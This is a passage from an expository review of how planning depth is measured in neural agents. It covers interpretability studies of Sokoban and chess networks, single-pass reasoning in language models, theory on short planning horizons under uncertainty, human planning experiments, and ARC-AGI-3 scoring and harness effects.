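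A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plan without a probe. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one activation for each square of the level. In a channel for "right", a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. They identified 59 channels that carry planned routes. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the 59 route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

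They also worked out how the network builds a route. It extends routes from both the boxes and the targets, one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so that another can take its place. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The 2024 study had not found this simple form of selection between alternatives. The weights that extend a route encode where a push moves a box, so the network has learned part of the transition rules.

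Changing these channels directly worked better than using the earlier probes, raising the success rate for the agent's own movements from 20.7% to 53.2%. The low figure in the table was partly due to the probes, which had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

### Looking ahead in chess without a search program

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The network still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't, because these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

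Their main method, activation patching, intervenes on the network without needing a probe. They altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by moving one piece, so that the strong network's choice changed but the weaker network's hardly did. They then ran the strong network on the altered position and copied its activations for one square, in one layer, into a run on the original puzzle. If the correct move became less likely, the original activations for that square had held information the network needed.

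The network's choice of first move depended unusually heavily on the square where the third ply (the player's next move) would land. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the square altered in the puzzle, replacing the activations of the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third ply with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

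In these puzzles, the network's decision depth is at least three plies, although an evaluator who counted only the search program would record a search depth of zero. The selection of puzzles limits how far this result extends. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

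Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh plies. The landing square of the fifth ply affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but to very different degrees. The effect was strong when the opponent captured on the player's landing square twice in a row and the fifth ply then went elsewhere, and barely detectable when the fifth ply landed where the opponent had just moved. Probe accuracy for the seventh ply was low, though still better than for a random network.

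Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect from an agent that compares lines. A single number for the network's planning depth would not capture these differences between positions.

### Language models that may not write

Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed language models, but they can prevent a model from writing down its reasoning. Any planning then has to happen inside the network, in the single pass that produces the answer. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used this approach on a task whose required planning depth they controlled exactly.

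Each problem is a star-shaped graph, with several branches of equal length running out from a central node. The prompt lists the links and gives the end of one branch as the target. The model must name the first node on the way there. If the branches from the central node S are S–A–B–C and S–D–E–F and the target is F, the answer is D. Nothing near S distinguishes A from D, so the model has to trace the links between F and S, which takes more steps when the branches are longer.

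Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems of a single depth and gave it no feedback on intermediate steps. The table shows the greatest depth at which the models performed better than guessing, except in the last row, where they solved the problems.

| Models and conditions | Steps |
|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, trained on one depth and tested on the same depth | 5 |
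| Best trained models, tested on deeper problems than they had practised | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Models trained to write out the path | 20, the most attempted |

Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, although models trained on easier problems could solve some of these longer ones. Discovering the method was therefore harder than carrying it out. Other researchers had trained small networks on a mix of shallow and deep problems, and these networks managed at least 15 steps, so the figures in the table are not a fixed limit on what a network can compute in one pass.

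A depth also counts as reached if performance is detectably above chance for just one number of branches, so the seven-step result does not mean GPT-5.4 can reliably plan that far. The model dates from March 2026, and Xu and colleagues could not train it on the task.

Since some models can take several steps in one pass, the language models in the four-in-a-row study might have evaluated replies that they didn't write down. The graph results don't show that they did, because tracing a branch back from its end involves no choices, while a game requires the player to compare several replies at every step.

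### A forager that sees only part of its world

Nothing was hidden from the agents in these studies. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in an environment where most of the map is out of sight. Their ForageWorld is a grid of 96 by 96 cells with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep, and avoid predators that chase it on sight. The cows spread out from fixed places and run out locally when the agent eats them, so it has to leave a patch and return later. The reward at each step depends on its health, food, drink and energy:

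$$R = 0.1 \times \Big(1 + \sum_{x} \operatorname{sign}(x - 5)\Big),$$

where $x$ stands for each of the four quantities in turn and 5 is half its maximum. The agent earns 0.5 if all four are above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below.

The agents learned over three billion steps with PPO, the algorithm used in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests. They had no explicit model of the environment. Their memory was a recurrent network that carried 512 activations from one step to the next. The standard version was also trained to predict its position relative to its starting point.

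In new arenas, with no further training, the agents first explored in widening loops and then returned directly to food they had found. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 choices between patches and found that the agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without recurrent memory survived for much less time. These results are good evidence of memory, but an agent can return to remembered food without predicting what will happen on the way.

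To look for planning, the researchers trained linear decoders, probes that predict a quantity instead of a label. Each used the 512 memory activations to predict where the agent would be a given number of steps later, or where it had been that many steps earlier. The researchers trained the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest, so the decoders couldn't succeed by matching neighbouring steps. They predicted position relative to the starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into both the future and the past.

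Simmons-Edler and colleagues checked this result in several ways:

- **Chance level:** they compared the decoders' errors with a baseline calculated from the agent's average displacement per step.
- **Frame of reference:** decoders for positions relative to the agent's own body did no better than chance.
- **Arena:** they varied the number of arenas to check that the decoders didn't depend on the features of particular ones.
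- **Training:** decoding improved as the agents gained experience.
- **Position task:** in agents trained without the task of predicting their own position, decoding fell to chance. These agents also did worse in large arenas, though not in small ones.

The decoder could have beaten the average-displacement baseline by recovering only the agent's present position, which is a simpler explanation than the long-range planning that Simmons-Edler and colleagues infer. An agent's present position is quite informative about where it will be 50 steps later, especially as these agents slept on about a quarter of their steps and periodically returned to the start. This would also explain why decoding reached equally far into the past and why it depended on the position task. A comparison with a decoder that receives only the agent's present position and direction of travel would test this explanation.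 Simmons-Edler and colleagues also didn't alter the memory to see whether the agent then walked somewhere else. The range of 50 to 100 steps therefore measures how far ahead position can be predicted, and planning may account for little of it.

### What carries over to hidden rules

ForageWorld hides the map, but its rules stayed the same throughout the three billion training steps. None of these studies hid or changed a transition rule, so any conclusion about hidden rules is partly inference.

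The Sokoban and ForageWorld studies show that an evaluator can label activations with the agent's own later behaviour, without calculating the best solution. It's less clear that this would work while an agent is still discovering the rules. Its moves 20 steps later would depend on what it learned in between, so even a perfect planner might not have chosen them yet, in which case a probe would find nothing. The labels also have to mean the same thing across many runs. "Direction of the next push" works for thousands of Sokoban levels, but games like those in ARC-AGI-3 differ in their mechanics, and each might need its own labels and probe.

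An agent can plan ahead even when it has learned the wrong rule. In the corridor with two keys, an agent that is wrong about which key opens the door may plan every action to the goal and still score zero. In principle, a probe could detect this plan and show that the agent's mistake was about the rule, which no score could show.

The probe's reading is hard to check. Once the door fails to open, the agent does something else, so its later moves no longer match the plan, and a correct reading counts as an error. The reading can't be checked against the best line under the true rules either. Jenner and colleagues couldn't know which line Leela had followed in the puzzles it failed, so they excluded those puzzles. An evaluator could train the probe on runs where the agent has the right rules, apply it where the agent has a wrong one, and confirm the reading by intervening on the network. The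 closest existing evidence comes from Bush and colleagues, whose probe showed the Sokoban agent planning an impossible route and then replacing it. However, that agent had misjudged a position under rules it had practised.

A probe trained before a rule change may also fail afterwards. Existing probes work well on new layouts. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the Sokoban network's output stage with probes, and the resulting agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were both wider and taller than any in training. Bush and colleagues give examples of their agent planning while walls appear and disappear. Both cases change the layout but not the effect of a push, which still moves a box by one square.

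If the agent keeps learning after a rule change, it may store its plans in different activations, and the old probe would miss them. If its weights stay fixed, the probe may instead find a long, clear plan that no longer works. For example, the Sokoban network's weights encode where a push moves a box, so if a push began to move boxes two squares, the network might keep building routes for the old rule. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator could train a new probe on runs after the change and repeat the interventions with both probes. If only interventions with the new probe steer the agent, the plan has probably moved to different activations. If neither set does, the agent may have stopped planning, or it may store its plans in a form that a linear probe can't read.

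## Why can a capable planner look short-sighted when the rules are uncertain?

To plan, an agent has to predict what each of its actions will do. If it is still working out the rules, some of those predictions will be wrong, and a long plan depends on more of them than a short one. An agent that can search dozens of steps ahead may therefore earn more by taking a small reward nearby. An evaluator who sees only that choice can't tell whether the agent is unable to look further or doesn't know the rules well enough for looking further to help.

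### A reward ten steps away

Suppose an agent can either collect 2 points immediately or follow a ten-step plan that earns 10 points. It predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and the plan earns nothing if any prediction is wrong. All ten predictions are right with probability $p^{10}$, so the plan earns $10p^{10}$ points on average.

| Chance that each prediction is right | Value of the ten-step plan | Better choice | Greatest distance at which 10 points beat 2 now |
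|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.04 | Ten-step plan | 160 steps |
| 0.95 | 5.99 | Ten-step plan | 31 steps |
| 0.9 | 3.49 | Ten-step plan | 15 steps |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 2 points now | 7 steps |

The two options are equally good when $p$ is about 0.85. Two agents could run the same search program over all ten steps and still choose differently if one has a $p$ of 0.9 and the other 0.8. Uncertainty has the same effect here as a discount factor of $p$, because each step multiplies the value by $p$.

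The agent chooses a plan using its estimate of how reliable its predictions are, but its score depends on their actual reliability. If $p$ is 0.8 but the agent estimates it at 0.95, it will follow the long plan, expecting about 6 points, and will average 1.07. It will look more far-sighted than an agent that estimates $p$ correctly, but score about half as much.

The example also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the agent doubts only one rule, is 80% sure of it, and relies on it at all ten steps. The plan then has an 80% chance of success, so it is worth 8 points on average and the agent should follow it. A long plan can therefore still be worth following when a rule is hidden, but it loses the most value when each step depends on a different uncertain prediction. The example also doesn't let the agent check the outcome of each step and replan, which would allow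 it to recover from some errors.

### Planning with a model learned from little data

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed an agent that estimates the transition rules from experience and then plans as if the estimate were exact. The task's discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, determines how much later rewards count towards the agent's score. The agent plans with its own discount factor, $\gamma$, which may be smaller. Each discount factor corresponds to a horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Planners often use a shorter horizon to save computing time, but Jiang and colleagues showed that when data are scarce, planning with a shorter horizon can also raise the agent's score under $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

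They measure the cost of a policy by its planning loss:

$$\text{planning loss} = \max_s \left| V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\hat\pi_\gamma}(s) \right|.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the true environment, and $\hat\pi_\gamma$ is the policy that looks best in the learned model with discount factor $\gamma$. Both values $V$ are returns in the true environment under $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, and the loss is the largest gap over all starting states $s$. If the agent knows the rewards, none of which are negative, and has seen $n$ outcomes of every action in every state, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the planning loss is at most

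$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards. It equals the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, times the difference between the task's horizon and the planning horizon. The second term is the loss from errors in the learned model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon and halves when the amount of data, $n$, quadruples.

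The second term also contains the number of states $|S|$, the number of actions $|A|$ and the number of policies $|\Pi_\gamma|$ that could be best under some set of transition rules. When $\gamma$ is 0, the planner compares only immediate rewards, which are known, so errors about transitions can't affect its choice, and only one policy can be best unless there are ties. With a larger $\gamma$, more policies could be best, so one is more likely to look best only because of errors in the model. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small dataset.

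The table shows the bound for ten states, two actions, a largest reward of 1, a $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ of 0.99, a $\delta$ of 0.05 and 100,000 samples of each action in each state. It uses an estimate of the number of policies from *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018).

| Planning discount factor | Horizon | Neglected rewards | Model errors | Total bound |
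|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 99.0 | 0.01 | 99.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 90.0 | 1.4 | 91.4 |
| 0.97 | 33 steps | 66.7 | 15.4 | 82.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0 | 139.0 | 139.0 |

An intermediate horizon gives the lowest total. But no policy can lose more than 100 in this setting, so the bound is much too loose to predict how far ahead an agent should look. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that the full horizon gives the lowest bound only above about 900,000 samples. In practice, longer horizons become useful with far less data.

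Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, again with a $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ of 0.99. The agent learned each environment from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions, and the researchers recorded which planning discount factor gave the smallest loss. The best value rose with the amount of data in almost all environments, but its average stayed below 0.65. That is a horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 for the task itself. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

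These environments suit short horizons, because every action earns a random reward and the agent never has to complete a long sequence to get one. In the corridor with the key and the coin, a planner with a discount factor of 0.65 would value the goal at only 0.02 at the start, so it would take the coin, worth 0.1, even with a perfect model.

Limited search can have the same effect as limited data. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave a search program an accurate simulator of RockSample, a standard test problem with hidden state. The program sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 action sequences before each decision. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. The simulator contained the true rules, so the best depth was short only because computing was limited. Evaluators therefore have to hold the search budget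 fixed to attribute short-sighted choices to missing knowledge.

Experience with similar tasks also affects how far ahead it is best to plan. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied agents that face a series of related environments with only a few samples from each. Combining those samples with accurate knowledge of the average environment lengthened the best planning horizon and reduced the loss. An agent that has played similar games may therefore plan further ahead in a new game than one that hasn't, even if both have equal planning ability and equal experience of the new game.

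An agent can cope with a poor model without shortening its horizon or lowering its discount factor. Arumugam and colleagues also had agents plan as though some of their own actions would be random, which makes a plan less dependent on precise errors in the model. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and agents needed less as the model improved.

### Short horizons when the state is hidden

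*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends this analysis to agents that can't see the whole state. Its reference point is the Blackwell discount factor, above which the best policy no longer changes. Planning with a smaller discount factor can cause a loss, called bias, even with a perfect model. Planning in an estimated model adds another loss, called variance, which shrinks with more data.

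Their bound on the bias depends on how much the agent's actions can change what happens next and how much value varies between states. An observation that merges several states averages over their transitions, so actions can't appear to matter more than they do in the underlying environment. The differences in value usually shrink too. Lefebvre and Durand prove a limit on these differences, but it is useful only if the agent can still act well on what it sees. They also assume that the agent's summary of past observations retains everything relevant to the current state.

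In an experiment with 10,000 random environments of ten states each, the states were merged into fewer and fewer observations. The agent acted only on its current observation. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell, and when all ten states looked the same, a myopic agent was optimal. An agent with a memory might have worked out which state it was in, and the experiment doesn't show how far ahead such an agent should plan.

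Lefebvre and Durand also trained 150 agents with PPO to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount factor, 0.98, earned the most. With moderate noise, a lower one could do better, and with heavy noise none of the agents learned the task. PPO agents don't search when they act, so the experiment compares training objectives under noise and doesn't measure how many steps ahead the agents considered.

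### People in new and unpredictable games

People also seem to look only a short way ahead when a game is new to them. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reports an experiment in which 302 people each played five unfamiliar board games, once each, from a set of 40. The games were variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and rules, and in some of them completing a line loses. The researchers compared the players' moves with two search models. One searched a single step ahead and scored each move by simple features, such as how much it extended the player's line or blocked the opponent's. The other searched to a depth of about five, as in the model of practised four-in-a-row players.

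Across 9,892 moves, the one-step model typically gave the player's actual move a probability about 1.7 times as high as the deeper model did. Deeper versions fitted about as well late in the games, perhaps because fewer moves remained to consider. The players had read the rules, so hidden rules can't explain their short lookahead. They lacked experience of which positions are good, and van Opheusden and colleagues found that planning depth increased with such experience. The comparison doesn't isolate depth because the deeper model also scored features of the entire board, so some of the one-step model's advantage may come from its simpler evaluation.

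Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, varied how predictable a game was. Players moved down a branching tree of treasure chests by choosing left or right, with a number of points on every chest. Three experiments, each with 100 people, introduced chance in different ways:

- **Unreliable labels:** a chest could contain a random number of points instead of the number on its label.
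- **Changing values:** chests further down could change their values after each step.
- **Unreliable control:** the game could reverse the player's choice of direction.

Each experiment used five probability levels for these events, and players knew which one applied. As the probability rose, they spent less time thinking before their first move.

Lei and colleagues fitted models of players' choices in which either planning depth or sensitivity to value could vary with the level of chance. Sensitivity is how consistently a player chooses the option that looks better, and in a softmax rule it multiplies the values. If two options differ by 4 points, a player with a sensitivity of 1 chooses the better one 98% of the time, but with a sensitivity of 0.25 this drops to 73%. In the best-fitting models, depth stayed fixed and sensitivity fell as chance increased.

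An earlier version, *Human planning in stochastic environments*, had instead reported in its abstract that estimated planning depth fell. This reversal matters when fitting search models to learned agents, because an agent that chooses less consistently can appear to plan less far ahead.

Thinking harder can't remove the randomness in these games, but an agent can learn a hidden rule. Lei and colleagues suggest that people may plan more when planning can reduce their uncertainty. In the ten-step example, an agent with a $p$ of 0.8 might spend a few actions testing the rules. If this raised $p$ to 0.95 and the 2 points were still available, the long plan would be worth 5.99. The tests earn nothing, so an evaluator who looks only at rewards might count them as wasted moves, although this agent is planning further ahead than one that takes the 2 points at once.

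### When short-sightedness is a defect

Uncertainty may not explain every short-sighted choice. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) analyses planners with accurate models, for which a shorter horizon saves computing time but can only make the plan worse. Some agents seem to plan badly even when they know the rules, as the language models in the four-in-a-row study did. If one of these models takes the nearest reward in a game with hidden rules, the same weakness may be the cause.

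An agent may also use a discount factor or search depth that its designers fixed in advance. It then looks equally far ahead whether its model of the rules is good or bad. A short horizon may happen to suit a poor model, but the agent isn't responding to its own uncertainty.

The two explanations imply different behaviour as the agent learns. An evaluator could let the agent practise a task's transitions without rewards, pausing at intervals to measure how often it predicts the next state correctly and whether a reward ten steps away changes its choice. The test rewards and the search budget would have to stay fixed. In the ten-step example, an agent that judges its own accuracy well should switch to the long plan when $p$ passes 0.85, whereas an agent that can't plan that far should keep taking the 2 points even when its predictions are nearly perfect.

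A quicker test is to raise the distant reward and tell the agent about the change. When $p$ is 0.8, the long plan becomes the better choice once its reward exceeds about 18.6 points. An agent that considers all ten steps should switch if the reward rises to 25. An agent that looks only five steps ahead and counts any later reward as zero won't switch, however large the reward is.

The task must also not reward very far-sighted agents for making the same choice as short-sighted ones. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can take 10 points immediately or follow another route that yields 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor $\gamma$, the second route is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which is 4.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.1, 12.5 when it is 0.5 and 4.5 again when it is 0.9. Agents with very short horizons take the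 10 points because they heavily discount the 50, and agents with very long horizons take them because the −50 nearly cancels it.

Some learned agents adjust their planning horizons. The agent in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns how much its model's errors accumulate around each state and plans less far ahead where they are large. It learned more efficiently than the agents the researchers compared it with, but because they designed it to adjust its horizon, its behavior is not evidence that other learned agents do the same.

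Samiei and colleagues built an agent that learns how to weight several discount factors, and trained it on three grid tasks in turn. The weights changed between tasks, but the agent had no model and saw the full state, so the changes reflected the reward layout, not the accuracy of its predictions. In the last task, five runs favoured discount factors that performed worse than the best ones. None of these studies measured whether an ordinary learned agent's decision depth increases as its predictions improve.

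Jiang and colleagues' 2015 paper describes a way to estimate how far ahead the agent should plan at each stage. The method splits the agent's data into three parts, plans with a model learned from two of them, and scores the plan in a model learned from the third. It repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring, then selects the discount factor with the best average score. In the paper's random environments, this came close to the best fixed discount factor for every amount of data. An evaluator could give a planner the agent's data and the discount factor chosen this way, then compare the two sets of choices. If the agent keeps taking nearby rewards that this planner passes up, a lack of data is not enough to explain the agent's choices.

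## What do action counts measure in games without instructions?

In ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of agents in unfamiliar games, evaluators count the actions an agent needs to win. The count includes the actions it takes to learn the rules and those it takes to carry out a plan, so a poor score can come from either. An evaluator could instead find out how far ahead the agent looks by offering it distant rewards.

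### The games and the people who played them

The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the controls and the goal. At each turn it also receives a list of available actions, and sometimes a few frames of animation that show the effect of its last action. The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win," and the rest is only instructions for how to reply. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and avoided similarities to existing games. Nothing moves between actions, so the agent can think for as long as it needs.

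Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine its mechanics with new ones. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows a game in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. The third level adds a mirror line the player can move and pieces the player can select. An agent that understands the reflections can reuse that knowledge, but it has to discover the new controls before it can plan with them.

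To set a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for a level as the upper-median number of actions among the people who finished it, which is the third-lowest count when four or five people finish.

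This baseline overstates how efficiently people play in some ways and understates it in others. It excludes people who gave up, so the figure for a late level may come from a few strong players. Participants also completed about nine games per session on average, so they were often used to the format when they started a new game. But they earned \$5 for each game they solved and no bonus for solving it in few actions. The official prompt doesn't mention action counts either, whereas Han and colleagues told their agents to use as few actions as possible. An agent that beats the baseline under that instruction may be trying harder to save actions than the people were.

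### The scoring formula

If people need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An unfinished level scores 0. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints the cap inside the square, which would allow scores up to 1.32, but its text gives the maximum as 115%, and so does the version of the formula that Han and colleagues took from the official scorer.) Later levels count for more. In a game of $n$ levels, of which the agent finishes the first $k$, the score is

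$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all games. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three of five levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or 0.47. The first term in the formula stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on easy ones. An agent that finishes only the first three levels can't score more than $6/15$, or 0.40.

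Suppose a level has a baseline of 20 actions. One agent uses 20 actions to test the controls, then carries out a perfect 20-step solution. Another guesses the rules correctly at once but plans badly and takes 40 steps to reach the goal. Both score $(20/40)^2 = 0.25$, so we can't tell from the score that the first agent needs to learn rules faster and the second needs to plan better.

A perfect score wouldn't reveal planning depth either, because a 20-step solution can have a required depth of one. The foundation's designers made later levels harder by combining mechanics and didn't set a required depth for each level.

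### Should evaluators reward efficiency?

Without a penalty for wasted actions, an agent could get a full score by trying everything. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. It finished 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the states it had seen. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both explored as many actions as possible to find a winning combination by chance. The score discourages this by squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as people scores 1% instead of 10%. Because the score counts actions but not thinking, it favours agents that work out what they can before they act.

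The main objection to the formula is that it penalises informative experiments. With a baseline of 20 actions, one extra action spent experimenting lowers the score for a level from 1 to 0.91, and ten lower it to 0.44. The penalty is less harsh than it looks, because the people who set the baseline also had to explore. An agent loses points only if its exploration and execution together take more actions than theirs did.

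The penalty also depends on when the agent experiments. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions, and three agents each finish it in 120 actions.

| How the agent spends its 20 extra actions | Score |
|---|---|
| All on tests in the first level | 0.95 |
| Four on each level | 0.69 |
| All on tests in the last level | 0.75 |

The formula therefore rewards an agent for learning the rules early, which is sensible when they carry over to later levels. But if the last level introduces a new mechanic, the agent can't test it any earlier, and each test loses five times as many points as a test in the first level. The agent might then score higher by acting on a guess than by testing the mechanic first.

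The foundation also stops an agent on any level where it uses five times the human median number of actions, to limit the cost of testing. It considers the effect on scores negligible because such a slow solution would earn only about 4% of the level's credit. However, an agent that runs out of actions can't attempt the later levels, which count for more. When Han and colleagues raised both this limit and a 12-hour time limit, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games rose from 47.32 to 51.66.

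Agents with nearly equal scores at the top of the scale can still differ in efficiency. With Han and colleagues' full harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99, losing the point in one game. Opus 5 finished the games in 7,302 actions and Sol in 9,126, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. Evaluators who want to compare such agents therefore have to report the action counts themselves.

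### From below 1% to 99.9%

*ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 0.37%, when the benchmark launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. At that time, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and a level score couldn't exceed 1. By April, the foundation had adopted the more lenient rules described above, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

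The table gives official scores since then, from games the foundation keeps private. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for those two models, and *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter by Alberto, gives the one for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the next two, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the last two.

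| Model | Official score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) cites a score of 54.8 for a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but on the public games, which are easier. Opus 5, for example, scored 40.68 on those games.

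ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead in July to stronger reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The model also improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games.

The two results for GPT-6 Astra came out on the same day in September, and the 37-point difference between them came from the harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. If Astra works out a ten-step plan but notes only the next action, under the Standard harness it has to work out the other nine steps again, and it may make a mistake each time. With the Provider Adapter, it can continue with the old plan. Under the Standard harness, Astra can also lose rules it has discovered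 but not noted, so the gap doesn't show whether it lost its plans or its knowledge of the game.

The amount of reasoning made less difference than the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. There should be little reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the advantage probably came largely from keeping the rest of the conversation. Astra may still have planned, because a network can look several steps ahead in a single pass.

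OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness kept its reasoning and condensed older material. It scored 38.3 on the public games, compared with 13.33 in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 with Opus 5's 30.2, but that comparison mixes public and private games. Opus 5 scored slightly higher on the public games.

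François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, considers such settings fair if they are available to every customer and nobody developed them for the benchmark. That is a reasonable rule for a leaderboard. But to judge whether a model can plan, an evaluator also needs to know how it performs in other harnesses, because a low score in one harness doesn't prove that the model can't plan.

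In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build 27 harnesses for the public games, and the scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. They also ran one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a difference of a few points between single runs can easily be chance.

### Is perception the real difficulty?

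An agent can't find the rules of a game or plan a route if it misreads the picture. Banwait argues that perception, not planning, limits agents in ARC-AGI-3. Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, uses ordinary code to pick out the objects in each frame and calculate facts about them, such as which ones it can reach and which shapes match after a rotation. It passes these facts to a language model in a short briefing, along with guesses about what each object is for and a one-action test of each guess.

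Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game. When the model received the frame as rows of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without solving the level. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24. With a picture, a description of the scene and the ability to run code, it needed 6, compared with about 10 for people. The effect is large, but Banwait ran only one trial of each format.

In a second comparison, the model failed a harder level with only screenshots. It solved the level in 6 actions after Banwait added a briefing on the objects, the mechanics and how the parts of the level depended on each other. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and had only misperceived the scene. But the briefing also disclosed the hidden rules, so the model may have seen the scene correctly but failed to work out how the game worked.

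Sarbloh's results don't settle the question either. Its best-documented run, for which Banwait switched the briefing off, solved 143 of the 183 public levels. A run with the briefing on solved 138 levels in less time and had a higher mean score, 63.5 compared with 59.4. On solved levels, it typically used 0.68 times as many actions as people, compared with 0.77 for the run without the briefing. There was only one run of each kind, and the two also differed in other settings, so Banwait describes the difference as suggestive and not as a measured effect of perception.

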